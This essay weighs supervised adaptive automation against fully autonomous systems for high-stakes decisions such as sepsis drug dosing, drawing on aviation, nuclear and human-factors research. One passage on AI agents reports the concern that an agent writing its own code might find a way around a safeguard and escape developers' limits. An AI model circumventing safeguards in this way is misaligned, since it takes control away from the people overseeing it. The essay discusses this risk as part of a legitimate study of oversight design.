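# Supervised adaptive automation or full autonomy for high-stakes recommendations in poorly understood domains

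## Supervised, adaptive and autonomous systems, and what incomplete knowledge means

Hospitals, courts and child-welfare agencies use computer systems that recommend which drug to give a patient, whether to release a defendant before trial, or whether to send an investigator to a family's home. Human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have long asked how much a machine should decide by itself, starting with aircraft and undersea vehicles. The question is harder in medicine and social services, where people often lack reliable knowledge of which action leads to which outcome.

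Suppose a doctor is treating a patient in septic shock, a condition in which the body's response to an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. She has given fluids, but the pressure is still too low, so she now has to set a dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A bedside computer can calculate a dose from the monitor readings and laboratory results. The best-known system of this kind, the AI Clinician, was trained on the records of past intensive-care patients.

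The hospital could arrange the work in four ways. The doctor could set the dose without the computer. The computer could propose a dose, and the pump would change only when the doctor approved. The computer could set the dose for patients who closely resemble many earlier ones and pass the remaining cases to the doctor, which researchers call deferral. Or the hospital could choose full autonomy, where the computer sets every dose and nobody approves it or can veto it.

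### Levels, stages and loops

The usual way of grading such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* and described ten levels of automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, has a plain version of the scale. From low to high, it runs roughly as follows:

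1. The machine gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out an option once the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for that.
10. It acts with no human involvement.

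The doctor working alone is at level 1. If the pump waits for her approval, she is at level 5, or at level 4 if she has to type in the dose herself. From level 7 upwards, the pump starts the drug before she can object. The scale doesn't cover whether she can still stop the pump, which is important because a person who can stop the machine keeps some authority over it. When a task carries greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4 on the scale.

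Critics of the scale also complain that a single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the ward, a monitor can record the blood pressure and a program can estimate the patient's risk of death, both without help, while the doctor still picks the dose and a nurse sets the pump.

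The reverse also happens. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022), in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, used a large survey of German workers, some of whom took instructions from software or production machines. A substantial part of the automation was in making decisions, which people then carried out. For example, when a nurse follows an on-screen instruction to turn a dial, her work looks manual, although the machine has made the choice.

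A third set of terms describes the person's role. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), which covers aircraft and spacecraft, distinguishes people in, on and out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action, which suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors its status and gives guidance, which suits work too fast for a person to approve every move. With the human out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions. Hobbs and Li think this may be appropriate where regular contact with an operator is impossible.

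One septic patient can need more than one of these types of system. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, advises clinicians to keep adjusting the drug so that average arterial pressure stays within about 5 mm Hg of its target. A doctor on the loop could leave these small, frequent corrections to the pump. Adding a second drug is a separate decision, which she usually has time to consider. But Hobbs and Li's criteria cover only speed and communication. They leave out how well anyone understands the effects of the actions, and in sepsis that is often the main difficulty.

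### Systems whose share of the work changes

In the third arrangement on the ward, the division of labour differs from one patient to the next and can change during a single patient's treatment. The FAA defines adaptive automation as the flexible, real-time allocation of tasks to the user or the system to meet the demands of the moment. Researchers commonly distinguish it from adaptable automation by who makes the change, as Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) explain in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, though their own classification treats the two together. If the pump begins to regulate itself because sensors show that the doctor is busy with a cardiac arrest in the next bed, the automation is adaptive. If she presses a button to make the pump regulate itself before she leaves, it is adaptable.

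Feigh and colleagues sort the possible triggers by source: the operator, the system, the surroundings, the task, and the time or place. On a ward, these could be an overworked doctor, a failing sensor, a sudden drop in the patient's blood pressure, the start of an operation, or the night shift. The researchers also warn that reassigning a task does not necessarily reassign responsibility for the result or authority, meaning the power to alter how the work proceeds. The machine may take over a task while the doctor remains responsible, and either may have the authority. If the machine has it, the doctor has to answer for something she could not control.

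Neither adaptive automation nor full autonomy has to involve learning. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe adaptive automation as a preset response in which the system switches when a measurement crosses a threshold fixed in advance. They reserve the word "autonomy" for technology that learns and can respond to situations its designers did not plan for. In arguments about who should decide, however, a system is fully autonomous if nobody approves its decisions or can veto them, so even a fixed table of doses wired to a pump can qualify. A program that retrains itself every night on new records could still submit each dose to a doctor, whose authority would stay the same as the recommendations changed.

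The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, installed in American F-16 fighters since 2014, is an adaptive system that already takes control from people in matters of life and death. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it level and pulls it up. It waits until after a human pilot would have reacted, so that it does not interfere with normal flying. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. It contains no machine learning, and it works in a domain with almost no doubt about causes. The effect of the manoeuvre is known, as is what would happen without it, and the result is plain within seconds. The system's success is therefore weak evidence about domains that lack these conditions.

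### Four ways of not knowing

Domain knowledge is incomplete when people do not reliably know how actions change outcomes, even if data are plentiful. In sepsis, for example, the quality of knowledge varies widely from one step of treatment to the next. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign prefers norepinephrine to dopamine as the first drug, with high certainty in the evidence. If norepinephrine and a second drug, vasopressin, fail to maintain blood pressure, it suggests adding epinephrine, with very low certainty. For patients who still have poor circulation after the initial fluids, it suggests either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid. Windsor (2026), in *Hot off the presses*, a summary of the guidelines for clinicians, notes that "very low" may mean that there are no studies or reliable data.

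Four different conditions can lie behind such ignorance, and they call for different remedies.

The effect of a recommended action may be unknown. Methylene blue, a dye that doctors sometimes give when other drugs have failed, may improve blood pressure, but the Surviving Sepsis Campaign found too little evidence to say whether it improves survival and made no recommendation. Of the campaign's panellists, 69% never or almost never use the drug as a rescue treatment, and about 8% usually or almost always do. A computer that learned from these specialists' records would learn their conflicting habits.

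The outcome may be delayed or noisy. Blood pressure responds within minutes, while survival takes days or weeks to determine and depends on much besides the dose. A patient can die after the right treatment or recover after the wrong one, so a single case is weak evidence of whether a treatment works. A system that learned from blood pressure would get feedback sooner, but it might count methylene blue as a success for raising blood pressure even if the drug saved no one.

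Another problem is that only the outcome of the chosen action can be observed. A judge who detains a defendant does not find out what that person would have done if released, and a doctor who gives one dose does not see the result of another. Qi and Xiong (2026) show in *Same Predictions, Different Harms* how much this can conceal. Suppose that under either of two treatments, a patient is equally likely to enter any of three intermediate states of health, and that half the patients in each state do badly. Half of all patients then do badly under either treatment. These figures fit two models equally well. In one, each patient would fare the same under either treatment. In the other, a third of patients do badly under the first treatment but would do well under the second, and another third would do the reverse.

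Even with a very large randomised trial, researchers could not tell these two models apart from such figures, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. The difference doesn't matter to a hospital that plans to treat everyone alike, since the average result is the same. A hospital that hopes to fit the treatment to the patient would gain nothing under the first model but could gain a lot under the second, if some feature observable before treatment shows which third each patient belongs to.

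Lastly, conditions change after the data are collected. The 2026 sepsis guidelines contain 46 statements on matters the 2021 edition did not address. A hospital that follows them will treat patients differently from those in its older records, so a system trained on those records will give advice based on care that is partly out of date. Bacteria, drugs and the mix of patients also change.

Collecting more data of the same kind helps considerably with noise. It helps much less with drift, and not at all with untried actions or unobserved outcomes.

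### Predicting an outcome and knowing what an action does

A program can forecast deaths from sepsis very accurately without showing a doctor which dose to give. The forecast estimates how often patients like hers have died under the care that doctors usually gave. To choose a dose, she needs to know how this patient's chances would differ between doses.

Causal inference, the study of how to establish effects from data, has a notation for this. Write *Y*(1) for the outcome if the patient receives a treatment, *Y*(0) for the outcome if she does not, and *X* for her recorded characteristics. The quantity that matters for the decision is the conditional average treatment effect,

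τ(*x*) = E[ *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x* ],

the average difference the treatment makes among patients with characteristics *x*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts two rules for using a model. In practice, agencies often act when the predicted risk passes some threshold. If higher values of *Y* are better and there is no limit on how many people can receive the treatment, the best rule is to act when τ(*x*) is above zero.

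The two rules can pick different people. *Just Trial Once* (2025) simulates a system that alerts clinicians to patients who are about to develop a disease. The patients fall into four groups. Those in the first group are the most likely to fall ill, but an alert raises their chance of survival by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 in each of the other groups. One model sends alerts for the first group and one other. A second model sends alerts for the other three groups, and more patients survive even though it predicts the disease less accurately. The numbers are invented, so the simulation shows that such a reversal can occur, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

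A short piece of algebra in *2-Step Agent* (2026) makes the point more sharply. Let a patient's outcome be

*Y* = *X* + *N·A* + noise,

where *X* is her initial health, *A* is the amount of treatment relative to some standard dose, and *N* is the effect of each unit. Past doctors chose *A* without regard to *X*, and it averaged *μ*. The best possible prediction for a patient with health *x* is then *x* + *Nμ*. If doctors tended to give one unit more than the standard and each unit helps by one, the prediction is *x* + 1. If they tended to give one unit less and each unit harms by one, the prediction is again *x* + 1. A perfectly calibrated model, one whose predictions match the outcomes on average, is therefore compatible with a treatment that helps and with one that harms.

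In the paper's example, a decision-maker would rightly give the treatment without a prediction. When she sees a perfectly calibrated prediction but is wrong about what past doctors did, she withholds the treatment, and the expected outcome falls by one unit. Once she learns the true historical average, she draws the right conclusion from the same prediction.

The hospital can estimate τ(*x*) from its records by comparing similar patients who received different doses, but only if nothing outside the records influenced both the dose and the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives a human decision-maker's own assessment as an example of what can break this condition, and sepsis care involves many such assessments. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign tells clinicians to recognise unstable shock by physical examination, from signs such as mottled skin or an ashen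 appearance. If doctors gave more of a drug to patients who looked worse, and nobody recorded how they looked, then the patients with the highest doses will have died more often and the drug will appear more dangerous than it is. A doctor's unrecorded impressions may therefore be a reason to keep her in charge, but they also bias the data that a system would need to replace her.

This also affects deferral. A system that handles the cases it can predict confidently and defers the rest may not defer a patient whose death is nearly certain, even though nobody knows whether another drug would help.

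### The three positions

Supporters of supervised adaptive automation argue that the system's share of the work should change with conditions while a person keeps authority over its recommendations. Supporters of full autonomy argue that a system that achieves better outcomes than people should decide alone, because human approval or overrides would on balance make its decisions worse. Others argue that the choice is wrongly framed, because more automation need not mean less human control, and the design of the whole decision process matters more than who makes the final decision.

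Much of their disagreement is about facts. The doctor can see the patient's skin and the system cannot, but it is uncertain whether such extra information helps people decide better than the system or misleads them about as often as it helps. Her approval protects the patient only if she notices when the system proposes a bad dose. People also disagree about how to gain the missing knowledge, since learning what a dose does may require giving different doses to similar patients, which someone has to authorise. If a system performs well under supervision, the hospital still has to decide how much evidence, and what kind, would justify letting it act without her.

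## The case for keeping a human in charge

Supporters of supervised automation argue for keeping a human in charge because a wrong dose can do great harm and people can find out little beforehand about whether the system's doses are right. This argument doesn't require doctors to calculate doses better than computers. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) counts a system as high-stakes if errors have severe consequences, uncertainty or time pressure is high, and oversight has little chance of reversing an error. A last-resort drug for septic shock can meet all three conditions.

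No single author gives the whole argument, but writers on human factors and AI supply the parts:

1. A wrong action can do grave harm that nobody can undo.
2. Because people do not know reliably what the actions do, they cannot show beforehand that the system chooses well. It will also meet cases that its designers never thought of, and sometimes it will break down.
3. A person with authority reduces the harm, because she knows relevant things that the system does not, notices some of its errors, or makes its mistakes easier to reverse.
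4. She can do this only if she stays informed, involved and in practice. Too much automation erodes all three and too little overloads her, so the right amount depends on conditions at the time.
5. Whoever answers for the result should have the power to control it.
6. Therefore the system's share of the work should change with conditions, while a person keeps authority over its recommendations.

The argument linking responsibility to control comes from aviation. In the NASA memorandum *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) argued that pilots must be in command of a flight because they are responsible for it. To command, they have to be involved, and to be involved, they have to know what the automation is doing. The FAA likewise holds that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively, and that they need an active part in the work to be able to respond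 in an emergency. Billings's argument would hold even if the autopilot flew better than the pilot, but it depends on who is responsible. If a hospital made the manufacturer answerable for each dose, this reason for keeping the doctor in command would no longer apply.

### Choosing a stage and a level

Parasuraman and colleagues, who divided the work into four stages, also proposed a procedure for deciding how much of each stage to automate. The designer picks a stage and a provisional level, then considers how automation at that level might change the person's workload, situation awareness (her grasp of what is happening and what will come next), readiness to check the machine, and skill. If the effects are bad, the designer tries another level. If they are acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong outcome would do. The result is a range of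 acceptable levels for each stage.

The procedure can support giving control to the machine. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (Arakawa and Yakura, 2022) discusses the ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots to pull up when they are about to fly into the ground. The system is at level 4 on the ten-level scale because it only suggests an action. According to Billings, accidents of this kind fell sharply after airliners began to carry it in 1975. But pilots often perform badly at such a moment, and a failure to respond is fatal. Arakawa and Yakura say that designers are therefore replacing the warning with systems that take control automatically, which is level 7.

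Suppose a patient in septic shock is already receiving norepinephrine and vasopressin, but their blood pressure is still too low, and the computer recommends adding epinephrine. Suppose also that the designer has provisionally put all four stages at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the doctor.

In a hospital, automating information gathering is easy to justify, because automatic readings save the doctor work and a nurse can check a doubtful sensor against a second instrument. Automating analysis can also be justified. If a program estimates patients' risk of death, the hospital can compare its estimates with the number of patients who die, and a bad estimate does no harm until someone acts on it.

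Choosing the drug is different, because at level 7 the doctor would learn about the epinephrine only after the pump had started it, and she would get less and less practice at making such choices. The designer therefore drops to level 5, where the pump waits for the doctor's approval, and then applies the reliability test. Unlike a blood pressure monitor, which is reliable if its readings match the true pressure, a treatment recommendation is reliable if patients usually do better with it than they would have done with the alternative. The hospital cannot count how often that happens, because it sees only the outcome of the treatment each patient received, and the evidence behind the choice of drug is weak. It could count how often the computer agrees with its doctors, but this would only show that the computer imitates people who do not know the answer either.

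The system's reliability at this stage is therefore unknown, and the computer might be choosing very well. But a high level of automation requires either good evidence of reliability or errors that do little harm. Neither condition holds here, so the choice of drug stays at level 4 or 5.

Carrying out the order can be more automated than choosing it. Once the doctor has chosen epinephrine, the pump can deliver it and make small corrections, because flow and blood pressure show within minutes whether the pump is doing what she ordered.

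Arakawa and Yakura divided the work even more unevenly in executive coaching, where a coach talks with a manager one-on-one and tries to read the manager's posture and gestures. They first tried software that labelled emotions, but expert coaches began to ignore it once its labels contradicted what they saw. Their next system, REsCUE, flags moments when the manager's behaviour departs from its usual pattern and leaves the coach to interpret them. It is at level 10 for gathering and analysing information and at level 1 for choosing and carrying out an action. The researchers reasoned that coaches miss cues while busy running the session but have no difficulty interpreting the cues they notice. That is a reasonable basis for dividing the work, though the paper reports no measure of whether the coaches' interpretations were correct.

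### Tasks that rules do not cover

A second way to divide the work is by the kind of thinking a task requires. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) added expertise to the engineer Jens Rasmussen's three categories of behaviour, which are based on skill, rules and knowledge. She argued that uncertainty tends to rise from skill to expertise. Her advice is below, next to comparable tasks in sepsis care.

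| Kind of task | Example from flying | Cummings's advice | Comparable task in sepsis care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding a heading, height and speed | Automate, if the sensors are reliable | Holding blood pressure near a target |
| Rule | Following the procedure for an engine warning | Perhaps automate, if the rules are well established and tested | Starting norepinephrine before other drugs |
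| Knowledge | Deciding whether to land on a river or try for an airport | Leave the decision to a person, and let the machine organise and filter information | Choosing what to add when two drugs have failed |
| Expertise | Handling failures under very different conditions | Leave it to a person, with the machine as a teammate | Treating a patient whom no guideline fits |

The less a task can be reduced to known rules, the more it needs a person. Uncertainty can also make an apparently simple task unsuitable for a machine. Driverless mining trucks hold a course so exactly that engineers have to program in some variation to keep them from wearing ruts in the road. But in 2014 surgeons still guided robotic instruments by hand, because the instruments could not sense their surroundings well enough to correct their own errors. Rules can also fail when information is missing. A route planner may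 choose a slow road because it has no report of an accident there.

Cummings thinks people do better than software when no rule covers a case, because they can reason from past experience, while software uses only the variables its designers thought important. She cites an experiment in which one operator controlled several robots in a search task, and the results were up to 50% better when the operator could coach the automation than when it worked alone. This is good evidence that human guidance can help, but in a search it is soon obvious whether the robots have found anything.

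Part of her case is out of date. In 2014 she could cite a much-praised program that recognised cats in unlabelled pictures with 15.8% accuracy, and she wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers "for now". Today's AI agents make plans for situations that nobody programmed them to handle. The argument therefore has to rest more on uncertainty itself, and it is less clear that uncertainty is a reason to prefer a person.

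According to Cummings, people become experts by using their knowledge under widely varying conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any. But a pilot quickly finds out whether the response to a failure worked. A doctor who adds a third drug may never find out whether it helped, so years of difficult cases may not teach her which drug to choose. Cummings also describes a case in which people failed to handle uncertainty. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the pilots, who lacked the knowledge and experience to cope with the false readings, crashed the plane.

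### Why nuclear plants keep their operators

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argues that nuclear plants still need people even as automation improves, for three main reasons. Some tasks have such serious consequences that human judgement should be involved. Events will occur that no designer foresaw. People are also the last line of defence when automation degrades or fails. The review also mentions practical obstacles, such as tasks that are too expensive to automate or for which no suitable sensors exist. It informs the commission's staff but is not regulatory guidance.

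The point about unforeseen events is strong in a nuclear plant. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor well, so an operator who faces a new combination of faults can work out from first principles what opening a valve will do. Doctors often lack this kind of understanding of sepsis. It is valuable for a doctor to recognise that a case is unusual, but the doctor may still have little basis for choosing a treatment.

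Automation fails often enough to matter. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's figure that something technical goes wrong on about 20% of normal commercial flights, usually without drama. She objects to the argument that frequent pilot error shows a need for more autonomy. Pilots are involved in every accident because they are on board trying to fix the problem, and accident statistics leave out the flights on which they succeed. Judging whether removing pilots would make flying safer requires counting those flights as well as the accidents.

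Still, a person is a useful last line of defence only if she can take over. O'Hara and Higgins themselves discuss Flight 447, on which the autopilot disconnected after the sensors failed and 228 people died. The official investigators thought the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. O'Hara and Higgins see such accidents as a reason to vary the amount of automation, not to remove operators from plants. Operators could hand over tasks when events move too fast for them, and take back work in quiet periods to stay alert and keep up their manual skills. They might also take over when they have information the automation lacks, for example that a piece of equipment is about to return from maintenance.

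The claim that serious consequences call for human judgement sounds the most obvious of the three, but it is the hardest to defend as it stands. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to test it. They compare the expected value of leaving a detection task to a person with that of leaving it to a machine. In a simple version, where correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss is

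*L* = *p* · *m* · *C*ₘ + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *C*𝒻,

where *p* is the probability that something is wrong, *m* is the probability of missing it, *f* is the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and *C*ₘ and *C*𝒻 are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm. Whoever has the lower *L* should do the task.

High stakes make it more important to choose the better decision-maker, but they don't show whether that is the human or the machine. In an invented example, one patient in ten is about to go into shock. A nurse misses 20% of these patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. A monitor misses only 10% but raises a false alarm for 30%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 5, the expected harm per patient is 0.19 with the nurse and 0.32 with the monitor, so the nurse should decide. If a miss counts as 50, the expected harm is 1.09 with the nurse and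 0.77 with the monitor, so the monitor should decide. The two are equal when a miss counts as 18. Raising the stakes favours the monitor here because it misses fewer patients. With some other error rates, it would favour the nurse.

The test also shows what evidence is missing when people do not know what an action does. The hospital can find out whether a patient went into shock, so it can estimate all four error rates. It cannot find out which patients would have lived if they had received epinephrine, so it cannot estimate how often the computer or the doctor wrongly withholds the drug. This lack of evidence counts against letting the computer decide alone, but the hospital has no better evidence about the doctor.

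### Giving up control to AI agents

A more recent version of the case concerns AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. At the lowest of their five levels of autonomy, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, which they call fully autonomous, the system writes and runs its own code beyond any limits its developers set in advance.

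The researchers collected claims about agents from research papers, product descriptions, case studies and news reports, and sorted them by the values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they considered how the benefits and risks change as the agent gains control. An early mistake can spread through all the later steps, and steps that look safe separately can do harm together. An agent that writes its own code might also find a way around a safeguard. The researchers conclude that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. But their analysis also includes benefits that can grow with autonomy, such as greater efficiency when the system is accurate. Because they did not measure how often agents cause harm, they can identify ways for things to go wrong but cannot show whether the risks outweigh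 the benefits.

Their definition of full autonomy is also narrower than the one that matters on the ward. A program that can only set a pump's rate does not write code and cannot start an unforeseen chain of actions, so the worry about agents escaping their limits does not apply to it, even if nobody can veto its doses. The demand that people should always be able to say no still applies.

Mitchell and colleagues support this demand with a false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. They date it to 1980, though the news story they cite describes an alarm in 1979. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the mistake came to light only when people compared different warning systems. The example shows how valuable a supervisor can be when she has a second source of evidence, since other sensors could settle whether the missiles were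 there. The doctor can also check the computer's reading of a patient's condition against her own examination, but she has no second instrument for checking whether epinephrine will help.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people should supervise AI agents, because an agent's mistakes can be serious or irreversible and developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance. But they also argue that today's agents wear down the attention and skill that supervision requires, so putting a person in the loop is not enough to make a system safe. They say developers should give the supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

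### Does ignorance favour the person?

When a system cannot predict whether epinephrine will help, its recommendation may be wrong. That alone does not justify letting the doctor decide, because she may not know either. Her authority is justified only if she has more relevant knowledge than the system, can notice its errors, or can make its mistakes easier to reverse.

Cummings argues that people know more, or at least reason better, when uncertainty is high. Arakawa and Yakura make the same argument about coaches, and O'Hara and Higgins give the example of the returning equipment. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) state that human judgement and an understanding of context remain essential in high-stakes decisions, but do little to show that people decide better. Parasuraman's procedure tests how reliable the automation is, but not how well the person would choose without it.

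What the person knows also matters. A doctor who sees mottled skin has learned something the computer may have missed, and this could correct a wrong assessment of how sick the patient is. But if nobody knows whether epinephrine works better or worse in patients with mottled skin, she can't use the observation to decide whether to give it.

The argument that a human will notice the machine's errors is stronger for some errors than for others. A doctor can see that a dose is ten times too high, that the record belongs to another patient, or that a sensor has fallen off without knowing the best treatment. She is much less likely to notice that the computer has chosen the worse of two plausible drugs. Mitchell and colleagues use the missile alarm to argue that people can catch a machine's mistakes, while O'Hara and Higgins largely assume this when they call operators the last line of defence.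 Several supporters of human control also give reasons to doubt it. Cummings notes that people struggle to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and Parasuraman and colleagues say designers must check for complacency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends that people work with AI systems where wrong decisions can do serious harm, as in healthcare or policing, but warns that people often trust the systems too much and that some decisions come too fast for them to review.

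These authors offer the least argument on whether having a person in charge makes mistakes easier to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable ways to override an agent, but an override that stops the next dose can't undo one already given. If high-stakes errors are by definition hard to reverse, the doctor's authority matters most before the drug is given. This favours a system that waits for her approval over one that informs her afterwards.

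She could also proceed cautiously by starting with a small dose, watching the blood pressure and stopping if it does not respond, but a program could follow the same rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also recommends sandboxing, or restricting what an agent can affect. A fixed maximum dose on the pump would similarly limit the damage, even when nobody was watching. The need for caution is therefore a reason to put a person in charge only where the designers cannot write down in advance what caution requires.

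## How adaptive automation works and what experiments found

Adaptive automation follows rules that its designers write in advance. They decide what the system measures, what reading makes it switch, which task moves to the machine, whether the person can refuse the switch, and how they get the task back.

On the ward, a sensor might detect that the doctor has left the bedside. After two minutes, the pump would start making small corrections to the norepinephrine dose to keep blood pressure near the target she set. A tone would alert her to the change, and she could cancel it. When she came back, the pump would keep adjusting the dose until she confirmed that she was ready to take over. She would still choose the drugs.

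O'Hara and Higgins, in their review for the US nuclear regulator, describe a system of this general kind in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. In normal operation, the operators choose between manual control, manual control with guidance from the computer, and automatic control. The computer cannot change a safety system, so it prompts an operator to do that by hand. If it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown, the system switches to manual control. This keeps people in charge during emergencies, but it adds to their work when they are busiest.

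### Five kinds of trigger

In 1992, Parasuraman and others distinguished five kinds of trigger for adaptive automation, according to *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009). The triggers are critical events, the operator's performance, their physiology, a model of the operator, and hybrids of these.

Triggers based on critical events are the easiest to build. In a military aircraft, the start of a certain kind of attack can switch on all the defences at once. But these triggers work only for events that someone anticipated. The designers of a hospital system could list a cardiac arrest in the next bed, but a drug interaction that nobody had yet described would trigger no change in automation because they could not have listed it. In a poorly understood domain, many of the important events may be missing from the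 list. Event triggers also don't depend on whether the person needs help, and one doctor may cope easily with an emergency that overwhelms another.

A performance trigger scores the operator's work and brings in the machine when the score falls, so nobody has to foresee the cause. However, as Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control*, the operator has to do badly before help arrives. The designers also need a task that they can score.

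Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and electrical brain activity might give an earlier warning. They are hard to interpret because emotion, speech and movement also change them, and some people dislike being monitored all day. A model of the operator needs no such sensors. For example, a program can compare a pilot's actions with a set of known plans to work out what the pilot is trying to do, or predict that two tasks will interfere because both require listening. Such a model goes wrong when its assumptions about the person's behavior are wrong.

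Hybrid systems combine different kinds of triggers so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2013), which O'Hara and Higgins describe, students moved a simulated robot arm. The amount of automation changed when a student asked for a change or when performance fell, and the students could override the automatic changes. They generally performed better and had a lower workload with this hybrid than with fixed automation or either trigger alone.

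Apart from critical events, these triggers mostly detect when a person is struggling. A rested doctor with only one patient would not set off any of them, even if nobody knew much about the drug she was about to give.

### When to switch and what to hand over

If a reading hovers around the threshold, the system may switch back and forth, which Inagaki calls short cycling. Scallen and colleagues (1995) tested this with a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted people's performance. Taylor and colleagues (2013) suggest a short delay before each switch to check that the new condition lasts. A designer can also set two thresholds, so that the machine takes over at one reading and gives the task back only at a clearly different one.

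Even a single switch can disrupt people's work. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues (2007) in which students played the video game Tetris, sometimes with a display of where the falling block would land. Turning the display on or off during play disrupted their thinking. These switches followed a timetable, so some may have come at bad moments. But Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011), who tied the automation to the demands of a simulated military task, found that switching also hurt performance when people were already busy. This is a problem for adaptive automation, whose main purpose is to help busy people.

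The benefit also depends on which task the computer takes over. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) had 40 people with no experience direct simulated air traffic while watching a gauge. The computer used their performance on the gauge to estimate how much attention they had to spare and decide when to automate part of the traffic task. During the automated periods, people did better when the computer gathered information than when it made decisions. O'Hara and Higgins report much the same result from a very similar experiment by Kaber and colleagues (2005), where adaptive automation helped more with gathering information and carrying out actions than with analysis and decisions. A system that recommends drugs automates part of the decision stage, where the results were weaker.

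### Who should do the switching

Billings's principle that the pilot must be in command suggests that the person should decide when the machine takes over. Two experiments offer some support for this. In half of Clamann's trials, the computer suggested each change for the person to accept, and in the other half it imposed the change. During the automated periods, people performed better when the computer only suggested changes. Kidwell and colleagues (2012), whose work O'Hara and Higgins review, had students supervise several autonomous vehicles. The students did better and felt more confident when they chose the level of automation themselves than when it changed automatically based on their performance scores, but their workload also rose.

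That extra work is the main objection to having people do the switching. The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, pointed out in 1988 that a person with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Harris and colleagues found that automatic switching could work better when the workload rose suddenly, and that tired people were less likely to turn on automation when they should have. A doctor resuscitating one patient may not think to press a button at another patient's bedside.

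Inagaki distinguishes three ways to divide authority between person and machine. Under "emergency logic", the machine takes over without approval. Under "executive logic", it prepares everything and waits for approval. Under "automated display logic", it takes over the less important displays so that the person can concentrate on the rest. The American Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against attack, offers a similar choice. The crew can run everything by hand, let the machine do everything except press the fire button, or let it defend the ship alone when there is no time for a person to act.

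Inagaki also used a mathematical model to show that who should have authority can change within seconds. Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. Below a certain speed, called V1, the pilot should brake. Above it, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to decide, the alarm may be false, and a burst tyre can feel like a failed engine. Inagaki compared the expected losses and found that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the circumstances.

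This result undermines the rule that a person should always have the final say, but it depends on knowing roughly how much harm each mistake would do. Engineers can calculate where an aircraft will stop if the pilot brakes late. A doctor choosing a third drug for septic shock usually has minutes rather than seconds, and nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a wrong choice, so the model is little reason to leave that choice to the computer.

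Shared authority can also leave people unsure who is in control. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode for abandoning the landing. The autopilot commanded a climb while the pilot pushed the aircraft down, each counteracting the other, and the plane crashed. Inagaki describes a less dramatic example in cars with adaptive cruise control. When another car cuts in, the driver may wait for the system to brake, although it is still following the car further ahead. On the ward, the doctor would make the equivalent mistake if she thought the pump was still controlling the blood pressure after it had returned the task to her.

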